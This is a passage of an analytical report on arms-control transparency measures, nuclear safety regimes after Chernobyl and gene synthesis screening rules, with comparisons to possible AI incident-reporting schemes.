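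According to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, the decisive meeting took place on 26 June 1986, when Gorbachev unusually invited his negotiator in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee. Grinevsky supported inspections and the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, opposed them. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, and at the end of August Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. Grinevsky told reporters there, "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*).

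Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, gives a similar account, in which Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Grinevsky overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Hotta also rejects the idea that the Chernobyl accident that April was decisive. Western concessions helped. Britain and West Germany drafted a compromise that raised the proposed threshold for notice from 6,000 troops to 10,000. They had also been ready to make concessions on inspections, which suggests that the Soviet decision owed more to Gorbachev than to Western pressure. Lundin notes that the armed forces of several countries strongly resisted inspection, so Soviet generals were not alone in their reluctance.

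American officers carried out the first inspection under the Stockholm agreement near Minsk in August 1987. A year later, four West German officers spent three days checking Soviet and East German troops on exercise in East Germany. In December 1987, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections, and treaties on conventional forces and long-range missiles followed. The sequence fits the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of exercises before it accepted them for missiles. However, Gorbachev was behind both decisions, and he might have allowed missile inspections without the Stockholm agreement.

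The 1986 text already contained the exception that Russia later exploited. A state that calls an exercise without warning its own troops need not notify other states in advance, and need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. From 2013 Russia used this exception to hold a series of very large "snap" exercises. It also declared other exercises to be just below the size limits. In 2017 it announced 12,700 troops for its Zapad manoeuvres with Belarus, 300 below the number that requires observers, while Western governments believed the real total was several times higher.

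The Vienna Document also lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Ukraine did so in April 2021 and again in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near its borders, but Russia did not attend the meetings. Before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, satellite images had shown the build-up and the United States had publicly predicted an attack. Transparency can correct mistaken fears of an attack, but in this case the warnings were accurate.

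### The Open Skies Treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two powers photograph each other's territory from the air, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989 for NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Their members signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each party could fly unarmed observation aircraft over any part of another's territory. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based mainly on its size. The quota was up to 42 for the United States, and the same for Russia and Belarus together. The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival. Officials from the host country inspected the aircraft and its cameras and then flew on board. The treaty limited the resolution of the pictures to about 30 centimetres,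 enough to tell a tank from a truck. The host could restrict a route for flight safety but not to keep a military site secret. Any party could obtain copies of the pictures.

The parties to the Open Skies Treaty had completed 1,500 flights by 2019. Between 2002 and 2016, the United States flew over Russia 196 times and Russia flew over the United States 71 times. The treaty did not limit anyone's forces, but it made foreign surveillance flights over closed military areas routine, with officers from rival countries sharing an aircraft. It was most useful to states without good satellites, but even Washington gained pictures it could show in public without revealing what its satellites could do. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near Crimea, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine to show support.

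Meanwhile, disputes over access built up. From 2014 Russia limited flights over its heavily armed exclave of Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted air traffic. It also barred flights from a strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent but Georgia and most other parties do not. In September 2019 Russia refused to allow part of a flight over a major military exercise. The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit with restrictions of its own, including on flights over Hawaii.

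In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations. It also accused Russia of using the flights to photograph American infrastructure as possible wartime targets. European allies shared many of the complaints but urged Washington to stay, since they depended more on the flights and thought the disputes could be settled. They had some grounds for thinking so, because in February 2020 Russia had let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight exceed its limit on flights over Kaliningrad.

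The American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect in November 2020. The flights had too few defenders in Washington because satellites already supplied most of what they showed. Moscow then considered the treaty unequal, because American allies could still photograph Russia while Russia could no longer photograph the United States. It asked the remaining parties to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to Washington. Russia did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The treaty remains in force without the two countries whose rivalry inspired it.

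### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, used transparency to support limits on long-range nuclear forces. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* explains, each side could have 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers in total. Every six months the two governments exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their forces. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repairs. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

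Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. During New START inspections at missile bases, the hosts therefore told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its front end but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. According to the US State Department, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023. Both had met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

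The two governments agreed to halt New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When Washington tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect the treaty's limits. In the speech announcing the suspension, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may have had other motives, but he was describing the security side of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

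Each side's remaining ability to verify the treaty also fits their theory. American officials detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but in three consecutive annual reports the State Department could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. National technical means could help verify the limits on large, visible launchers, but verifying the warhead limit required on-site inspections.

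In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister promised six days later to respect the limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new agreement covering Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, neither of which New START limited.

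The case for an informal freeze was that it would have few drawbacks. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster if the two sides started to compete. The analyst Nikolai Sokov thought that limits without inspections would be largely symbolic, though they might add a very small degree of predictability (Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Both can be right, since a freeze would remove one reason to build up without giving either side much confidence that the other was complying.

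### Whether transparency needs good relations

Sceptics argue that confidence-building measures work only when relations are already improving, which would make them least useful when states most need them. The origins of the Incidents at Sea Agreement partly support this view. Moscow ignored the American offer in 1968 and signed in 1972, when both governments wanted a successful summit and were about to sign their first limits on long-range missiles. But relations were still tense. In the same month as the signing, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using.

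The agreement then had to function in much worse conditions. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in an Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) recounts that American officials thought of postponing the next review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They also had eight alleged Soviet violations from April 1980 to raise. A legal adviser pointed out that the review was the place to raise them, and that cancelling it might let Moscow claim that the agreement had lapsed. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish social programme.

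The Incidents at Sea Agreement faced its hardest test in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The American fleet commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled the message to the Soviets as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said they stopped. At the agreement's 1984 review, another American admiral found the Soviet delegation eager to restore confidence.

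In autumn 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles after NATO began to deploy new ones in Europe, and the other East-West arms talks stopped too. Only the Stockholm conference, which governments had agreed in September to hold, went ahead. Kosaka argues that it helped calm the crisis. At its opening in January 1984, the American and Soviet foreign ministers met privately and agreed to resume talks on conventional forces. Kosaka relies mainly on Western archives, which may exaggerate European diplomats' role, but a Soviet expert of the time also said that Moscow would not have agreed to resume talks in a purely bilateral setting.

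The Stockholm conference produced no measures until 1986. Existing measures can keep working after relations sour, but new ones seem to need leaders who want an agreement. The 1986 agreement only partly fits the latter claim, because American-Soviet relations had stalled again that spring and the Europeans kept the talks moving.

Winkler argues that the naval agreement has endured because its negotiators designed it for periods of tension, when a captain's mistake might look like an act of war. An Air University review of his book adds that the two navies cooperated partly because of the wider hostility. Cooperation made each side's crews safer, and the Soviet navy valued a relationship that the other Soviet services did not have. Downs and colleagues would probably reply that the agreement survived because it required so little.

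Since 2014, the arrangements that let foreigners enter or fly over national territory have broken down, while one that only required a message lasted longer. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so despite suspending New START. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, judge such modest launch-notification agreements durable and successful, and recommend extending them to more countries. Notifications can keep a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they don't show how many warheads the other side has.

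### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held a summit in Shenzhen. In their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they affirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation, but set no limits on weapons and no timetable for the talks.

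Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*), so equal limits would either stop its build-up far below its rivals or require them to make deep cuts. A dialogue on risk avoids that problem because none of the three has to give up a weapon to take part.

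Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocks the nuclear pledge as a recycled vow because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made it in Geneva in November 1985. The pledge's history is not a clear guide to what will follow. The 1985 summit preceded the Stockholm Document and the 1987 missile treaty, but negotiators were already working on both subjects. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the pledge in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

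The promised dialogue also does not meet the test that UN experts proposed for transparency measures in 2013, because the leaders did not specify which officials would meet, when, or how they would proceed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said only that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) advised modest expectations and suggested practical steps that would count as progress. One was for the United States and China to start negotiating advance notice of missile tests, which each already exchanges with Russia, but the declaration does not include this step.

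## Nuclear power safety after Chernobyl: shared standards and peer review

Nuclear power is the clearest case of rival states accepting shared safety standards. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within about ten years, governments had agreed on a treaty on warning each other of accidents and another on reviewing each other's safety records. In the same period, the companies and ministries that ran reactors formed an association to inspect each other's plants. None of these arrangements limits how many reactors a country may run or sets a penalty for running them badly.

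### What the Soviet government withheld and disclosed

At first the Soviet leaders were themselves misinformed. The first official report they received, translated in the National Security Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), described the fire as out and an evacuation as unnecessary. A commission sent from Moscow found that the situation was far worse. The authorities then evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, but they still told other countries nothing.

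On 28 April 1986, the Politburo discussed making a public statement. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), show that Mikhail Gorbachev asked for a quick announcement, while Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion anyway. Swedish scientists had already detected the fallout, and Moscow published a brief notice that day.

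Much remained secret. According to the Politburo's records, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment by 12 May, and 345 of them had symptoms of radiation sickness. On 8 May the health ministry had raised the permitted dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist who copied these records, argues that the new limits explain why hospitals soon discharged so many patients.

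In August the government was far more open. A delegation of 28, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, presented its findings in Vienna to about 500 experts from more than 50 countries (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*). Legasov explained that the operators had been testing whether a slowing turbine could supply emergency power during a blackout. They had run the reactor at very low power, withdrawn most of its control rods and switched off safety systems. He also admitted that the reactor's design, known as the RBMK, had a flaw: its power could rise very rapidly if too much of its cooling water boiled. The head of the American delegation said he had "heard more than we probably expected" (Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*).

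But the delegation left out a fault in the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that slowed the reaction. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could cause a surge in power. Engineers had found the fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but made none. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, revised their 1986 report, which had relied on the Soviet account and mostly blamed the operators. One of the rules the operators had supposedly broken, a ban on running the reactor at low power, had not existed.

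The Soviet leaders knew by then that the operators were not solely to blame. On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, the head of the investigating commission, had told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*).

Even this incomplete disclosure helped outsiders find what was missing, because it included figures detailed enough to test the official explanation. Some analysts used the figures supplied in Vienna but could not reproduce the power surge that the Soviet experts had described. They looked for another cause and suggested the control rods, apparently the first in the West to do so. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

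### The Early Notification Convention

On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft a treaty on accident warnings. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on the text by consensus. The IAEA's members adopted the treaty on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed it immediately. It took effect on 27 October because it needed only three states to consent to be bound.

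The drafters worked quickly because they started from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 with Soviet help. Those guidelines had not led to a prompt warning in April. Hans Blix, the agency's head, was asked what difference a treaty would have made and replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986)). This supports the stepping-stone hypothesis, although it took a disaster to turn the guidelines into law.

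The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires governments to warn of accidents at any reactor and in other activities such as handling nuclear fuel and waste. The duty applies when radioactive material escapes or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention also sets out what the government must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected.

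| When | What the state must report |
|---|---|
| "Forthwith" | That an accident has happened, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location |
| "Promptly", as far as known | The facility, the cause and likely course of the accident, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and protective steps outside the site |
| At suitable intervals | Further developments, including when the emergency is expected to end |

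The convention sets no radiation level above which a state must report an accident, so the government that had the accident judges whether it could matter to other countries. That government can also ask others to keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, which would have been easier for outsiders to check, but the conference referred such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The treaty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

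Shcherbina said that Moscow had delayed its announcement because it did not realise that contamination would cross the border. A government could still offer that excuse, but it would be less convincing now that the treaty requires notification of releases that only "may" cross a border. The treaty is also easier to enforce because neighbours can measure fallout themselves, so a state gains little by hiding a large release. A warning system for AI incidents may lack this independent check.

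### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The operators' own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Representatives of 150 bodies that ran plants in 31 countries signed its charter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). WANO modelled many of its programmes on those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American companies had founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors.

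The main tool of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is peer review. Specialists from other operators visit a plant, watch its staff at work and report their findings to its managers. The first review took place in 1992 at Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors. WANO also circulates reports of accidents and near misses, so that an operator can fix a fault that has already caused trouble elsewhere.

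WANO keeps its reviews confidential, and an industry leader quoted in World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* called its work "largely unpublicized". Confidentiality lets managers admit mistakes without giving evidence to journalists or opponents of nuclear power. It also eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because reviewers' findings do not go to rival governments or the public. But people living near a plant cannot find out whether it did badly in a review or whether its managers acted on the advice.

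### Why an accident anywhere harms every operator

WANO attributes its founding to the lesson that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its reactors even though their designs differed from Chernobyl's. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany immediately shut eight reactors, and it closed its last three in 2023. A well-run company could therefore lose its business because a company on another continent ran its plant badly.

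Operators also risked little by helping each other. Most sold electricity in separate national or regional markets, so a Hungarian plant could show its weaknesses to foreign engineers without losing customers to their companies.

The same common interest can make reviewers too lenient. Legasov described the mood at the Vienna meeting as "solidarity, rather than criticism" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*). According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Western nuclear professionals stressed how different their own reactors were and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Both messages reassured a public that might otherwise have turned against nuclear power in general, but the emphasis on human error was misleading.

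AI developers share part of this interest. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring public hostility and strict regulation on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and a reviewer from another company might learn trade secrets worth far more than anything a visitor sees in a reactor's control room. A company may also hope to win business from a rival that has had an accident. People designing AI reporting schemes therefore cannot assume that companies will be as open with each other as nuclear operators were.

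### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The operators' association imposed no duties on governments. Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. It leaves each state responsible for its own plants and requires broad measures, such as safety laws, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, enough money and trained staff, and emergency plans. States must also review their existing reactors, make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close any plant they cannot upgrade.

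The negotiators deliberately left out binding technical standards. *Nuclear Safety*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that the draft relied on incentives to attract wide support, particularly from countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. Strict standards might have kept out the countries that most needed to improve.

The parties check on each other in a cycle that normally lasts three years:

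1. Each government writes a national report on how it meets its obligations. The American regulator prepared its 2026 report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.
2. Other parties read the report and send questions.
3. At a review meeting in Vienna, the government presents its report and answers questions from its peers.
4. The meeting records what the country does well and what it still has to improve. In April 2026, for example, it found four areas of good performance in Switzerland and one challenge, a possible long-term shortage of experts, according to the Swiss regulator ENSI (2026).
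5. The next national report describes what the government has done since.

A government that ignores its peers faces only their disapproval. Its citizens can add to the pressure if they know what it told other governments, but more than 20 years passed before every party's report was public (World Nuclear News, *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*). Attendance is also incomplete, with 87 of the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety taking part in the April 2026 review meeting, according to the French regulator ASNR (*10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

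The peer review cycle is designed for governments that control their own reactors. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022, and the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says their presence prevents Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Peer review cannot remove them. The reviews have continued despite the war, and the parties still agreed on a summary report.

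### Soviet-designed reactors after 1986

When GAO surveyed the parties for a 2010 report, most of those that responded found the convention useful for strengthening safety. They especially valued the duties to maintain an independent regulator and to write a national report. But officials who take part in a review have reason to think well of it, so what happened to the most dangerous reactors is a harder test of the convention.

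Soviet engineers began to modify the RBMK reactors in 1986. They limited how far operators could withdraw the control rods, added absorbers to slow the reaction, and planned to use more highly enriched fuel. The convention did not prompt these changes, since it took effect a decade after they began. Western governments later paid for further improvements at Soviet-designed plants, partly through a fund set up at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in 1993.

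Closures depended heavily on outside pressure and money:

| Plant | Reactors closed | What outsiders offered |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | The remaining three, 1991 to 2000 | A 1995 agreement on financial help from the G7 and the European Commission, to close the plant by 2000 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Two, 2004 and 2009 | EU membership and money for closure |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Two, 2006 and 2008 | EU membership and money for closure |
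| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | Four, 2002 and 2006 | EU membership and money for closure |

Ukraine shut the first of its three reactors in 1991 after a fire, before any such agreement. Bulgaria objected that it had made two of its four reactors safe enough to keep, but it had to close them to join the EU. Russia was not seeking membership and still runs several modified RBMK reactors. Russia belongs to the same convention and undergoes the same reviews as Lithuania, so the reviews alone cannot explain why Lithuania closed its RBMKs while Russia kept some running. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about oil tankers, whose owners complied with a safety standard once ports could detain their ships.

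### Fukushima and the Vienna Declaration

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan had taken part in the convention's reviews since 1999, and the plant's owner belonged to WANO. The ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed the regulator, although the convention required an effective separation between the two roles. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. Peer review had therefore failed to correct an obvious weakness in how Japan organised its nuclear regulation.

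After the Fukushima accident, Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, nearly all the parties with nuclear plants reassessed them or promised to do so, and governments revised the guidance for reviews. Defenders of the review process can cite these changes, but the changes were responses to an accident that the earlier reviews should have made less likely.

Switzerland proposed a stricter rule in December 2013. Its amendment would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Its most important provision was that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". Most of the world's reactors were already running, so this could have meant expensive refits.

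Diplomats quoted in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) said that Russia and the United States opposed the amendment. Some opponents argued that ratification by national parliaments would delay improvements and that a harsher convention might deter countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. Others feared the cost or considered the issue, in a European diplomat's words, "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*).

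Instead, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus on 9 February 2015 (reproduced in IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). The declaration applies the Swiss objective to new plants. For existing plants, it asks for regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves each government to decide what is reasonable. The declaration is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to report on how they were following it, starting at the 2017 review meeting.

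Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, defended the compromise in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. An amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, so even if it had passed, it would not have covered reactors in major nuclear powers such as the United States, China and India. Its likely supporters either had no nuclear plants or, like Switzerland, France and most other EU countries, already had similar rules. Rafael Grossi, who presided over the conference, warned against a "two tiered" regime.

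Wanner's argument is persuasive about the amendment, which would have changed little in the countries that accepted it. It is weaker as a defence of the declaration, because keeping the support of the major nuclear powers improves safety only if they do something they would not have done anyway. The declaration gives other governments an agreed text to cite when they question a country's old reactors, but no power to force upgrades or closures.

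## Gene synthesis screening and mirror life: standards and a proposed ban in biotechnology

Biotechnology has both shared safety standards and a proposed ban. Companies that make DNA to order have agreed on standards for checking their customers and orders, and some governments are turning those standards into rules. A group of scientists wants to prohibit mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to use either technology for weapons, but it leaves the supervision of peaceful work to national governments.

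### How companies screen orders

Laboratories often order genes online. They send a supplier the gene's sequence, the string of chemical letters that makes it up, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, put the market at about $6 billion in 2026, with more than 700 known suppliers.

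A supplier that screens its orders confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material, and uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a trained employee reviews the order and may ask the customer for more evidence, such as a licence. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz) calls synthesis a "key choke point" because it is the step where a digital design becomes physical material.

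The gene synthesis industry began screening orders before any government required it. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members follow a common protocol for checking customers and sequences and keeping records, so a customer turned away by one member should face the same checks at another.

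The protocol was stricter in one respect than the first US government guidance, from 2010. The guidance relied on the single closest match in a database, while consortium members had a person assess the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening these orders. It gives suppliers in different countries the same requirements, but they need not follow it unless a government or customer requires it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, tries to make compliance cheaper. It offers free, open-source screening software and leads a consortium that works on common standards, as *Closing the implementation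 gap* describes. IBBIS's founders chose Switzerland so that the organization would not seem to serve any one country.

Estimates of screening coverage differ widely depending on whether they measure market share or the number of suppliers. The industry consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world market, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. But IBBIS could identify screening at only 69 of the 700 or more suppliers. Both figures can be roughly right because a few large companies sell most of the DNA, and some small ones may screen without announcing it. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, mainly because few of those countries have clear rules.

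Suppliers also have a financial reason not to screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that companies that skip the checks save money and gain an edge over competitors that screen. The companies that screen pay for a safeguard that benefits everyone. This explains why many of them now want governments to make screening compulsory, much as chemical manufacturers once supported a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors.

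### National rules in late 2026

Governments differ in how far they have moved towards compulsory screening. Mehta and Hopkins compared the main jurisdictions, and the United States has since issued a new policy.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to recipients of federal life sciences funding | Buyers can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years |
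| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, but the guidance addresses all suppliers and users | None |
| China | No national guidance on screening | Nobody, but some large companies have joined the industry consortium | None |

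The American policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 genetic letters through a verified service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

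The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA. Apart from limited offline use, new machines will have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

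The main gap is that screening is required only for customers with federal funding. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens uses no federal money, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers rather than run two systems, but they are not required to. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, together with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI companies have their own interest in this, because screening by DNA suppliers leaves less of the burden of preventing misuse on their models.

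Scientists interviewed about the policy mostly welcomed it but doubted that it would be enough. The American bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), but warned that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

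The British guidance recommends many of the same measures as the American guidance. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes, for example, that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. But British companies can ignore their country's guidance without penalty. France has added synthetic DNA and RNA to its list of controlled pathogens and toxins but has not told suppliers how to screen for them, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

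China is the largest market without national screening guidance, but big Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen their orders. Mistrust between the US and Chinese governments makes it harder for companies to share information about suspicious customers, but the companies have still accepted the same protocol. Like nuclear operators, they could agree on a safety practice without waiting for their governments to negotiate one.

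Mehta and Hopkins expect trade to spread screening standards abroad, which diplomacy has not done. American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide, so a foreign company that wants their business would have to meet American requirements. Oil tankers similarly began to comply with a safety standard once ports could turn them away. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. That estimate is too high for the current policy, which covers only federally funded buyers, because it assumes a rule for the whole American market.

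Strict rules can also leave smaller suppliers behind. Zakaria and colleagues fear that suppliers in poorer countries will give up if governments require the most advanced methods from the start. They would rather have many companies start with basic checks and improve over time. The drafters of the Convention on Nuclear Safety made a similar choice when they left out binding technical standards so that countries with dangerous reactors would take part. But unlike a reactor, a gene synthesis customer can go to another country to find a less careful supplier. Gradual improvement would therefore help most if every supplier had to reach the basic level by a set date.

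### The 2025 test of the screening software

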